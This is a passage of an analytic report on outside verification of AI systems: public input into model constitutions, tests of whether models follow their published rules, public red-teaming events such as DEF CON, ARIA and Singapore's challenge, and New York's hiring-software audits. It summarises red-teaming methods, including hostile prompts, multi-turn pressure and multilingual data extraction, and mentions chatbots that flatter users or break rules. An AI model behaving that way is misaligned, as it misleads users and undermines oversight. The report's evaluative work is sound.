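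A pooled dataset can mislead if the people who join differ from those who do not. Suppose a new formula cuts the pay of 20 out of 100 couriers. If all 20 send in their receipts but only 20 of the other 80 do, the audit will show that half the couriers lost money, although only a fifth did. The couriers could reduce the error by recruiting people at random rather than asking for complaints. A complete answer would probably require the company's records, so a worker-led audit may work best as grounds for demanding them.

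Pooling also works only if people have useful information to share. A courier has a receipt for every job, and Hugging Face could trace what had happened on its own systems. The patients in the health-care study would first have had to discover that the program existed, then gather risk scores and medical records from thousands of Black and white people. Nobody outside OpenAI could have pooled the reasoning of agents running on a model it had never released. Pooling users' ratings of a flattering chatbot would only measure more precisely how much they liked it, but they could pool their conversations and have someone count how often it agreed with them when they were wrong.

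## Does public input into a model's rules change what the model does?

People may rate a chatbot highly even when it misleads them, so a developer might ask them to help write its rules instead of rating it. Supporters of these "collective constitutions" hope that a model trained on them will behave as the public wants. There is good experimental evidence that new rules change a model, but much less evidence that the model then follows them.

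### How 1,002 Americans wrote rules for a chatbot

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran the best-documented experiment, described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024). They used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's existing method for training a model on written principles. The model drafts answers, revises them in the light of a principle and learns from the revisions. In a further round of training, an AI system compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better, which replaces some of the human ratings developers would otherwise collect. To bring in the public, the researchers only had to change the list of principles.

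The study recruited 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region, though the survey firm's tools did not allow matching by race. Participants had to have recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted more spam. The sample therefore left out people who pay no attention to generative AI but may still be affected by it.

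Participants used Polis, an online tool for voting on short statements, and could add their own after voting on at least 30. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275. For example, they dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because a new principle would not give a chatbot any way to report it.

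From the votes, Polis identified two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers scored each statement *s* by its "group-aware consensus" (GAC), the product across groups of the estimated probability that a member agrees with it. With two groups, A and B, the formula is:

GAC(s) = P(agree | A, s) × P(agree | B, s)

The score is 0 if nobody in one of the groups agrees and 1 if everybody in both does. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 different ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72 and miss the cut-off, while one with 86% and 85% would score 0.731 and stay.

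Multiplying the two groups' agreement rates protects the smaller group. Suppose 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree with a statement. Its score is only 0.665, so it drops out, even though about 86% of all participants support it. That is the same overall support as for the statement with 86% and 85% agreement.

Chance also affected which statements passed the cut-off. If participants had spread their votes evenly over the 275 statements, each would have received about 139 votes, roughly 50 of them from the smaller group. An estimate of 85% support based on 50 people can easily be off by ten points, far more than enough to move a statement across the cut-off.

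### What the researchers decided for the public

The researchers, not the participants, chose the number 95. They had counted 95 ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and wanted the two lists to be comparable, partly so that the training would work. The median statement scored 0.70, so a longer list would soon have included more divisive ideas, and a shorter one would have left out ideas most people in both groups supported.

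The researchers also merged similar statements and reworded the results for training. Constitutional AI needs instructions for choosing between two answers, so the rewording can weaken a ban into a preference. One participant wrote "Never sexually harass", which the moderators expanded to "The AI should never sexually harass users". The final constitution instead trained the model to choose the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users".

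Every principle counted equally, although participants probably cared about some more than others. Nobody asked them what the model should do when principles conflict, such as when an honest answer would help someone hurt themselves. They also saw no examples of how a model might behave under each rule. These were defensible choices, and Huang and colleagues published the votes and their code so that others could try different ones. But the researchers edited participants' statements to write the constitution, and participants voted only on the original statements.

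### Two models that differed only in their rules

Anthropic then trained one model on the public constitution and another on the standard constitution it used for its Claude models. Everything else about the training was the same, including the data, settings and number of steps, so differences in the models' behaviour should come from the rules. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and more often described what a chatbot should do than what it should avoid.

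| Measure | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a test of knowledge and language understanding | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K, a test of school mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Raters' score for helpfulness | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Raters' score in the row labelled "Harmfulness" | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The public's rules did not make the model noticeably worse at knowledge questions or mathematics, and they seemed to reduce its bias. The BBQ test measures how far a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't include enough information to answer it. The public model was less biased than the standard one in all nine of the test's categories, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability.

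The results on OpinionQA are harder to interpret. This test compares a model's answers to opinion-poll questions with those of Americans from "very conservative" to "very liberal". The two models had similar political leanings, but the public model scored two to three points lower for every political group. Its answers were therefore less like those of Americans, even though a sample of Americans had written its constitution. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the public model declined to give an opinion more often. If so, the lower score may reflect the impartiality that participants had asked for.

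Raters compared pairs of answers and chose the one they preferred, so a higher score means more wins. The table labels one row "Harmfulness", but the text describes the same figures as harmlessness scores and then concludes that people found the standard model slightly more "helpful". Most likely, raters found the standard model slightly less harmful. A 22-point lead on this scale means winning about 53 out of 100 comparisons. The paper's summary describes this small but statistically significant advantage for Anthropic's own rules as equivalent performance.

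The experiment shows that changing the constitution changed the model, but not that the rules worked because they came from the public. One careful author who cared about objectivity and disability might have written a constitution with the same effects. To separate the effect of public input from the content of one particular constitution, researchers would need to compare several written by the public with several written by experts.

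### Nobody had tested the principles themselves

The bias result also does not show how well the model followed its new constitution. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that "our evaluations do not directly assess whether the models adhere to given principles". Under one principle, the model should ask for clarification when a question is unclear, but a model could get every score in the table without ever doing so.

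In the researchers' examples, the public model tended to agree when shown a principle from its constitution, while the standard model often did not. But a model can break a rule it endorses. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. This answer is better evidence because it concerns behaviour, and it fits the public's wish for factual answers. However, two of the researchers wrote the prompts specifically to bring out differences between the models, so the examples cannot show how often the public model kept to its rules.

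The Collective Intelligence Project led the consultation and worked with Anthropic to turn the public's statements into principles. Anthropic trained the models, and its staff ran the evaluations with help from paid raters. Nobody directly measured the model against the standard the public had set.

Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), at Nokia Bell Labs and British universities, noted in *C3AI* that researchers had yet to investigate how far models trained on written principles follow each one. They trained a small open model on 58 of Anthropic's principles. A separate AI judge compared its answers with those of the same model without this training, one principle at a time. If the training had made no difference, the judge would have preferred the trained model's answers about half the time. It preferred them 63% of the time on avoiding aggression, but only 34% on respecting human rights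 and 26% on being friendly.

The trained model won 45.5% of the time, averaged over all the principles, so by this measure training had made it slightly worse at following its constitution. Yet it improved on three general safety tests, including one that measured resistance to users who try to get around its safeguards. Since results on general tests can improve when adherence to the rules does not, the lower bias in Anthropic's experiment cannot replace a test of the principles. The model did best on cautious rules about what to avoid and tended to struggle with rules about what to do. This could be a problem for the public constitution, since more than half of its principles are of the second kind. But these results are weak evidence about Claude, because they come from a small model that was trained with a simpler method and judged by another small model.

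Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, trained small models on people's ratings of chatbot answers, rather than on the principles in the public constitution, and then used the constitution to test them. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 40 questions for each of the constitution's 75 clauses and ranked the answers. A model trained on a tenth of the data, from 145 people selected to match US adults on traits such as age, education and religion, won 62% of comparisons against one trained on ratings from all 1,394 people.

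Who supplies the ratings can therefore affect how well a model follows principles that a different group wrote. The study only ranks the two models against each other, so both may have followed the constitution badly. Matching a population's traits is not the same as consulting that population, since only 56 of the 145 raters were in the United States.

### Later exercises changed documents more than models

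OpenAI publishes its rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec. The company's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares this document with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant read 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible answers to each. OpenAI had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The participants' and the model's rankings agreed about 80% of the time and differed mainly on politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

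This figure compares people's preferences with one model's interpretation of the Model Spec. It does not measure how often ChatGPT gives the answers people want. OpenAI had generated three of the four answers to represent a range of opinions, and ChatGPT might never have produced the one that everybody preferred. The company also acknowledges that GPT-5 Thinking's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its rankings. The model could have agreed with participants partly because it had learned what people like, regardless of what was in the Model Spec.

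Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, and nobody checked the final proposals with the participants. This was consultation in Arnstein's sense. When OpenAI announced the results, the adopted changes had not yet entered the Model Spec, so there was no changed model to test.

In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, warns that developers might respond to public input by changing their published rules without changing their models. People outside the company could not detect this without evidence of how the models behave. Chan therefore wants developers to publish test results for every behaviour their rules cover, or explain why they have not tested it, and to report serious violations after release.

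In *Living constitutions*, a Danish proposal from November 2026, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) suggest that citizens should keep revising the constitution of a national AI model. Where people still disagree after discussion, the document would record the minority's wording beside the majority's. In a simulation, the constitution stayed stable even when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three quarters of the committee deciding on changes acted in good faith. This addresses a real worry about sabotage, but the participants were simulated. Beltoft and colleagues also openly assume that developers can make a model follow the document, and leave that step for later.

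Public constitutions also remain rare. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a research survey, concludes that major developers have explored democratic methods of deciding how models should behave, but that the industry does not seem to have meaningfully adopted them. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it was still investing in collective alignment. Anthropic has moved away from training Claude on a simple list of principles (Nolan, *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, 2026), so results from the 2023 experiment may not apply to its newer methods.

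### Testing models against their published rules

Once a developer publishes its rules, anyone who can query the model can check whether it follows them. Developers write most of these rules, but a public constitution would need the same kind of test. OpenAI tests its own models, as Guo and Wolfe (2026) explain in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. Outside researchers have also tested models, at Stanford and Virginia Tech in *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) and at the company Confidential Core AI in *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026).

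| Test | Who ran it | Prompts | Who judged | Answers that kept to the developer's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and Wolfe | OpenAI | 596, from everyday situations | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-4o 72%, GPT-5 Thinking 89%, GPT-5.4 Thinking 87% |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Outside academics | 20 for each rule, of varied difficulty | Each developer's own model | Anthropic 82%, OpenAI 76%, Google 64% |
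| Rhodes and Singer | Outside company | 4 for each rule, firm rules only | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-4o 64%, Claude Sonnet 97%, Claude Haiku 100% |

The percentages are not comparable across rows because the tests used different prompts and rules. The figure for Google is particularly doubtful because Google had no current rulebook to test. Ahmed and colleagues instead used the rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022, and Chan notes that it is unclear whether these still apply to Google's models.

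OpenAI's test covers 225 clauses of the Model Spec, with fewer than three prompts for each, so it would miss most rare failures. Guo and Wolfe advise readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously. GPT-5 Thinking was both the judge and the highest-scoring model. Improvement over time is also hard to interpret, because the rules change along with the models. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that its models followed the Model Spec much better than they had the previous May, but acknowledged that changes to its policies might explain some of the gain.

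None of OpenAI's prompts is meant to trick the model, but hostile prompts can lower compliance. In an outside test, Rhodes and Singer wrote four prompts for each rule, ranging from a plain request to one that pressed the model to break the rule. GPT-4o's compliance score was 21 points lower on the hostile prompts than on the plain ones, while the two Claude models each did about equally well on both. In *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda put models under pressure for longer, using conversations of several turns. They split Anthropic's rules into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's into 197.

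GPT-4o's low score is partly unfair. The Model Spec that Rhodes and Singer used appeared 16 months after the version of GPT-4o they tested, so OpenAI could not have trained that version on it. They also tested GPT-5.5, which came out after the Spec. On a smaller set of prompts, GPT-5.5 broke OpenAI's firm rules 32% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-4o and 22% to 23% for the Claude models. Their method also tends to drop qualifications from rules, which makes models look less compliant than they are.

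The choice of judge also affected the results. Rhodes and Singer rescored a sample of answers with models from Google and OpenAI, and GPT-4o's violation rate ranged from 22.5% to 42.5% depending on the judge. The models' ranking hardly changed, and OpenAI's model was the strictest judge overall, so bias in the Anthropic judge towards Claude models does not explain why they did better.

Outsiders also could not test every rule. Rhodes and Singer left out 88, nearly all from the developers' documents, because testing them would have meant asking for content that the companies' usage policies prohibit. These include rules the public might most want checked. An independent auditor would need the developer's permission to test them.

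A high score does not prove that a model learned its behaviour from its rules. Anthropic's Claude models scored 12 to 13 points higher on Anthropic's constitution than on OpenAI's Model Spec, but models from Google and Meta, which have no connection with either document, also scored 8 to 12 points higher on the constitution. Anthropic's rules were mostly easier to follow. After Rhodes and Singer allowed for this, no model showed a clear advantage on its own developer's rules.

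A developer could also wrongly credit a public constitution for behavior the model would have shown without it. Many participants in Anthropic's 2023 public consultation asked for a chatbot that was respectful, truthful and easy to understand, and a model might be all three without having been trained on their principles. To show that public input made a difference, the developer would have to test the model and one trained on other rules against each principle. Anthropic had a suitable pair of models in 2023 but did not run that test.

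Such a test would also need someone to decide what each principle means. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), most of them linked to Anthropic, wrote more than 300,000 queries that brought principles into conflict, and found thousands of contradictions and ambiguities in developers' rules. Ahmed and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI's rules required models to try to prevent imminent harm but also to give only generic advice. The AI judges failed several models for explaining how to perform CPR, even though the explanation might have saved a life.

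The people who proposed and voted on a public constitution's principles could help settle such cases. An independent tester could choose the prompts, show a sample of participants the answers from both models without saying which was which, and ask whether each answer followed the principles as they had meant them. OpenAI accepts that it would have had to go back and ask participants about its proposed changes, and about their effects on the model, to establish whether the changes reflected participants' wishes.

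## Public red-teaming: between consultation and testing

In public red-teaming, participants test a chatbot themselves by trying to make it fail and reporting what they find, whereas people who write principles for a model or judge its answers rely on someone else to run the test. This goes beyond consultation because it produces evidence of what the system did. But someone else usually decides which faults the testers look for, how much they can see and what happens to their findings.

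OpenAI makes many of these decisions when it invites outside experts to red-team its models, as Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. OpenAI's staff generally choose the initial areas to test, although the experts can add others. The company also decides which version of the model they get, writes their instructions and usually tells them how to record their findings. The paper lists independent assessment as one purpose of the exercise, but OpenAI designs the test even when the testers are independent of it. Public events can move some of these decisions from the developer to an outside organiser.

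### From a hackers' convention to a national pilot

In August 2023, 2,244 people at DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas, tried to make eight language models misbehave. They held 17,469 conversations and submitted 2,702 supposed failures. The organisers found that participants could more easily get a model to say something false than to break its rules. One likely reason is that developers had trained the models to refuse certain requests, which does not stop them from making mistakes. Developers have since replaced those models, so the event now matters mainly for its format.

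*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compares the DEF CON exercise with five run by AI companies. It reports that testers recruited from the public usually had 30 to 50 minutes for a task and could only query the model. Testers short of time tended to look for failures that were easy to produce, so harder ones may have gone untested.

In September and October 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried a more elaborate design in a pilot called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that had also helped run the DEF CON event, recruited the red-teamers. Any adult living in the United States could enrol, and 457 did, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), an account by people who organised or took part in such exercises.

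NIST asked red-teamers to try to make one kind of application reveal the plots of television series, another suggest meals that broke a user's dietary rules, and a third give false travel information. The plot spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information, which made the test safe to open to the public. But success at withholding spoilers does not necessarily mean an application would protect medical records.

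Five organisations submitted seven applications, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe in the pilot's evaluation report. NIST tested them with scripted prompts and with people using them normally, as well as with red-teamers. It then combined the judgements of trained annotators and the testers' own ratings into a risk score from 0 to 10. NIST (2025) gives three examples:

| Application and task | Scripted prompts | Red-teaming | Ordinary use |
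|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, because each did a different task. Comparing the tests of a single application is more informative. Red-teaming produced the worst score only for the travel application. The television application had a worse overall risk score in ordinary use than in red-teaming because ordinary users found it only moderately helpful, complete and satisfying. It did not reveal more spoilers in ordinary use. Annotators scored it slightly better there (3.58, against 3.75 in red-teaming), and ordinary users' answers about spoilers gave a risk score of zero. An exercise that asked people only to break the application's rules would have missed the users' moderate ratings.

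### What became of the CAMLIS results

Humane Intelligence chose red-teamers for its next event from the 30 highest scorers in the ARIA pilot. They met in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and computer security. Kennedy and colleagues stress that the red-teamers had varied backgrounds, but the organisers had selected them for their skill at making chatbots fail. The group was closer to a panel of outside testers than to a sample of the public or of people the systems affected.

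Four companies applied to have their models or applications tested, including a video generator and software that answers questions about documents. The red-teamers looked for six kinds of risk from a list published by NIST, a US government agency, and also judged how useful the list was for such tests.

Those involved completed a report, but the government never published it. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarises an investigation by the magazine WIRED, whose sources said the government withheld the findings to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said releasing similar studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden. NIST and its parent, the Commerce Department, declined to comment.

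By this account, the government made the decision, not the red-teamers or the developers. It is unclear who in government made it, and the explanation rests on unnamed sources. A year later, a paper by Kennedy and colleagues described the design of the exercise but gave no results for the four systems and called the government partner "undisclosed". Independence from the developers did not give outsiders access to the results, because the sponsor controlled publication.

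### Singapore's test of cultural bias

Singapore published much more about its own exercise. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, ran it with Humane Intelligence in November and December 2024. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology came to Singapore from nine countries, and 308 people from seven countries took part online. They tested four models in English and regional languages without knowing which model was which.

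Participants helped decide which biases to look for. Before the event, the specialists gave examples of bias and voted on which kinds mattered most in their own countries. Indian participants put caste first, and South Koreans put physical appearance among their top three, although neither category was on IMDA's initial list. IMDA and Humane Intelligence then chose the final five categories, including one for concerns particular to a single country.

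IMDA told participants to write as ordinary users would. One asked the model to write a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use, and to choose suitable names for them. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian one and the drug user a Malay one. The participant recognised local stereotypes that an auditor unfamiliar with Singapore could easily have missed.

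However, one answer does not show that the model relies on those stereotypes. There are six ways to match three names with three crimes, so a model that matched them at random would produce this combination one time in six. To find out, someone would have to repeat the request many times and count how often this combination appears.

Participants flagged answers they considered biased, and trained annotators decided which to accept:

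| Part of the exercise | Flagged | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person, English | 829 | 408 | 49.2% |
| In person, regional languages | 1,380 | 927 | 67.2% |
| Online, all languages | 3,104 | 1,887 | 60.8% |

The in-person percentages measure how often annotators agreed with participants, because the denominator is the number of flagged answers. IMDA calls them "success rates" and in one place wrongly describes such a figure as a share of all prompts. A model could have a high "success rate" even if it gave a biased answer only once in a thousand conversations.

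IMDA takes the higher percentage for regional languages as a sign that safeguards may work less well outside English, but acknowledges that participants' language skills affected the result. Some of the gap may also reflect stricter judging in English, because at the in-person event staff linked to IMDA scored the English answers, while an annotator for each country scored those in its regional language.

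The contest rules also affected IMDA's finding that 86.1% of accepted failures in the in-person event took only one prompt, which IMDA cites as evidence that bias is easy to elicit. Participants earned three points for a one-prompt failure but only one point for a three-prompt failure, and the organisers discouraged longer attempts. IMDA also notes that some prompts forced a model to choose between two groups, and suspects that models may simply have picked whichever came first. Readers can identify these weaknesses because IMDA published its instructions and scoring rules.

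Singapore's next exercise turned to data leaks. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to extract protected data from simulated applications. One participant needed 1.09 hours to get data from an application in English but succeeded immediately in Khmer. In GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, IMDA's Darshini Ramiah warned that safeguards that seem robust in English "can quietly fail" in other languages. The example is consistent with her warning, but it involves one person and an application built for the contest. IMDA promised a full report for later in 2026.

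### What a count of failures can show

The number of failures found in a contest does not measure how often a system fails in ordinary use. Participants at DEF CON submitted about 15 failures for every 100 conversations, but they were trying to cause failures, and some submissions may not have been real failures.

Some contests count unsuccessful attempts. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran one with the British government's AI Security Institute in 2025 and divided successful attacks by the total number of chats. This success rate ranged from 1.47% for the most resistant model to 6.49% for one of the least resistant. It is a better basis for comparing models than Singapore's percentages, although participants may have tried harder or used different approaches against some models.

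Gray Swan's figures still describe attacks rather than normal use. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), presents such contests as a way to assess how secure systems are under "adversarial pressure". Gray Swan relaunched its contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Larger prizes may attract better attackers and so make the contest a harder test of security, but they don't make it more representative of ordinary users.

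To find out how often ordinary users encounter harm, researchers need to observe ordinary use. NIST designed the part of ARIA that does this to show "whether, how often, and for whom" an interaction has good or bad effects. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning similar evaluations. Even with ordinary users, the failure rate depends on who judges the answers. In the ARIA pilot, annotators found that an application had broken its rules in 185 of 630 definite judgements (29%). In a separate set that NIST labels "calibrated", the figure was 49 of 267 (18%). Both sets combine different kinds of testing, so neither gives a failure rate for ordinary use.

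The instructions organisers give testers also limit what an exercise can find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods and ran simulations in which they changed only the instructions. They conclude that designers decide which range of risks an exercise covers, and that organisers should publish the instructions with the results. The simulations used AI agents, so they do not show how strongly instructions affect human testers. But people told to look for plot spoilers are unlikely to investigate whether an application flatters its users.

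NIST partly addressed this by asking red-teamers afterwards whether they had seen harmful results outside their assigned task. That lets people report unexpected results but does not make them search for any. Instructions also cannot make up for what an event leaves out. *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024), a Foreign Policy article, points out that DEF CON covered only text models. The event therefore provided no evidence about images, audio or video.

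A red-teaming event in which nobody finds a fault provides even less assurance. A random sample of thousands of ordinary conversations can miss a rare failure, as in the earlier example of dangerous advice, but researchers can calculate the chance of missing a failure of a given frequency. They cannot calculate this for red-teaming, because red-teamers do not choose their conversations at random. If red-teamers find nothing, the system may be robust, or they may have lacked the time, skill or information to find its faults. If a skilled team tries and fails to break a particular safeguard, that is useful evidence about the safeguard, provided the organisers publish what the team tried and how long it spent.

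### The charge of security theatre

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues accept that red-teaming can be valuable, but say that presenting it as an answer to every concern about AI safety "verges on security theater", a term for measures that make people feel safer without doing much to protect them. None of the six exercises they examined led to a decision not to release a model. Organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only half the cases, and outsiders often could not tell whether the developer had fixed the problems found.

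The finding about releases is limited evidence because Feffer and colleagues found their cases in public reports and news stories, and a company that abandoned a model after red-teaming might never have announced it. Five of the six cases were also companies' own exercises, so they are a poor guide to public events. The exercises were still useful because in every case they revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, but their results could not support broad claims of safety.

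Kennedy and colleagues agree that red-teaming is "not a silver bullet". They argue that public events correct two faults of in-house testing: a company's testers may be too alike, and its categories of harm may not fit the places where people use the system. They also argue that a public partner helps society decide what matters. Humane Intelligence's researchers had already accepted in the Foreign Policy article that public red-teaming could not replace other measures.

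Singapore's exercise supports the first part of this reply, because participants identified kinds of bias missing from IMDA's list. The CAMLIS exercise counts against the idea that a public partner necessarily serves the public, since residents never saw the report. The organisers' reply also leaves much of the original criticism unanswered, because a more varied group of testers may find more faults but cannot make a developer fix them or stop a release.

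Openness may also make developers less willing to take part. Feffer and colleagues cite earlier security researchers who warned that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that people may share less about weaknesses if they treat it as one. A developer that applies for a private exercise might refuse one whose organisers promise to publish its failures. Organisers who need the developer's consent may then have to choose between learning more and telling the public more.

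### When a public event counts as independent verification

Someone outside the control of the developer and deployer must choose the tasks and state in advance what claim the tasks will test. An instruction to "find anything harmful" may lead to useful discoveries, but it does not specify what result would count against the system. Participants can help choose the claim, as they partly did in Singapore. The organiser should publish the instructions given to participants. A developer may supply technical help but should not be able to rule out questions that might embarrass it.

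Testers need enough access to the system to support the claim being made. Black-box access is enough to show that a chatbot produced a racial stereotype, but not to establish that it has no hidden dangerous behaviour. The version tested also matters. Ahmad and colleagues note that testing a model before the developer has added all its safeguards does not show how safe the finished product is. An organiser should therefore identify the version tested and repeat important tests if the developer changes it.

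To estimate how often a system fails, testers must also count the attempts in which nothing went wrong. Measuring resistance to attack requires counting every attempt and reporting how skilled the attackers were and how much time they had, while measuring everyday safety requires sampling ordinary use. One verified failure is enough to disprove a claim that a system never does something, so a red-teaming event can disprove such a claim without estimating a failure rate.

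Finally, the organiser needs the right to publish a report, agreed before anyone knows the results. Feffer and colleagues suggest asking who will see the report, when and why, and requiring reasons for anything withheld. The organiser may have to delay publishing some details while a developer fixes a dangerous fault, but neither the developer nor a government sponsor should be able to suppress the findings indefinitely.

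Of these exercises, the ARIA pilot came closest to meeting the conditions. NIST chose the tasks, included ordinary use and published its methods and some results. But it identified the applications only as A, B and C in its example scores, so someone choosing a meal planner could not use the scores to decide which to trust.

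## What independent audits miss, and when auditors are not independent

New York City was the first place to require companies to commission outside audits of hiring software. Under Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools to choose among applicants must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. Researchers have studied the law closely, and their work provides unusually good evidence of what independent audits find in practice.

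### What New York's audits measure

The audits centre on the impact ratio. Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and the software puts forward 160 of the men and 102 of the women. The selection rate is 40% for men and 34% for women, and dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.85. Under a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule, US agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, so this tool would pass. Local Law 144 requires ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity and for combinations of the two, but it sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking that law.

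When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which can hide a large difference near the top. If 50 out of 100 men and 50 out of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the 20 highest scores all belong to men and the employer interviews only those 20 people, no woman gets an interview. *Local Law 144: A Critical Analysis of Regression Metrics* (2023) makes this general objection and shows that the measure can also miss bias in real recruitment data.

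The required audits leave out age and disability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules also do not specify whether the auditor should examine only the software or the whole hiring process around it.

Even the ratios that auditors publish may be unreliable. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed 116 audits from the law's first 16 months and found that 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the example above, suppose another 100 applicants did not state their sex but were all women. If the software rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 102 out of 400, and the impact ratio would fall to 0.64. If it put them all forward, the ratio would rise to 1.26.

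Gerchick and colleagues calculated similar limits for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants were split among the groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, 28% of the ratios could still have been below 0.8.

About 16% of the reports used test data rather than data from real applicants. In some cases the auditor had given invented applicants random scores, which would reveal nothing about how the tool treats people. One firm declared that tools had "passed" even though it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

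### Who published an audit, and who checked it

Few employers published audit reports or notices to applicants. In late 2023, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search for audits from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

The researchers could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law applies only if the software's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules a conclusion people had reached. Two employers could therefore use the same program and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

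Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, but employers may be publishing mainly the favourable results. Wright and colleagues cite a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), in which auditors said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, break the rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. An employer's lawyers might well advise against publishing a bad result, because it could help someone who sues for discrimination, whereas the city's fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation.

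Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. This is compatible with the earlier study's finding that nine of 386 ratios were low, because each audit can report many ratios. The earlier study's 13 distinct reports contained about 30 ratios each. If every ratio had the same 9-in-386 chance of being low, about half of such reports would include at least one low ratio.

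*Auditing Work* reports interviews with 16 auditors and other experts, who described their dependence on the companies they dealt with. The law binds employers, but the software's vendor often holds the data and may not want to share it. One auditor said the city's guidance on choosing data was so loose that "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but added that they would not. A client with no record of applicants' sex assumed that half were women, because half the population is. In some early audits, the employer used another of its own departments as the "independent" auditor.

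The city relied on complaints to enforce the law, so applicants had to report violations that they mostly could not see. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called this enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline never reached the department responsible. That department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The department agreed to most of the recommended changes.

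New York had both a channel for affected people and a requirement for independent audits, but each was too weak to make up for the other's shortcomings. Even a sound audit would not have required an employer to change anything.

### HireVue and the charge of audit-washing

A narrow audit can mislead people more when a company uses it in advertising. HireVue sells software for video job interviews. In 2020 it had ORCAA, a consultancy led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, audit one use of the software, which was to rank applicants for early-career jobs by their recorded answers and their performance in games.

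ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) concludes that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also warns that the audit was not comprehensive and that the use it examined may not have been typical of HireVue's business. ORCAA relied on HireVue's word that it had made the changes it promised, and did not check.

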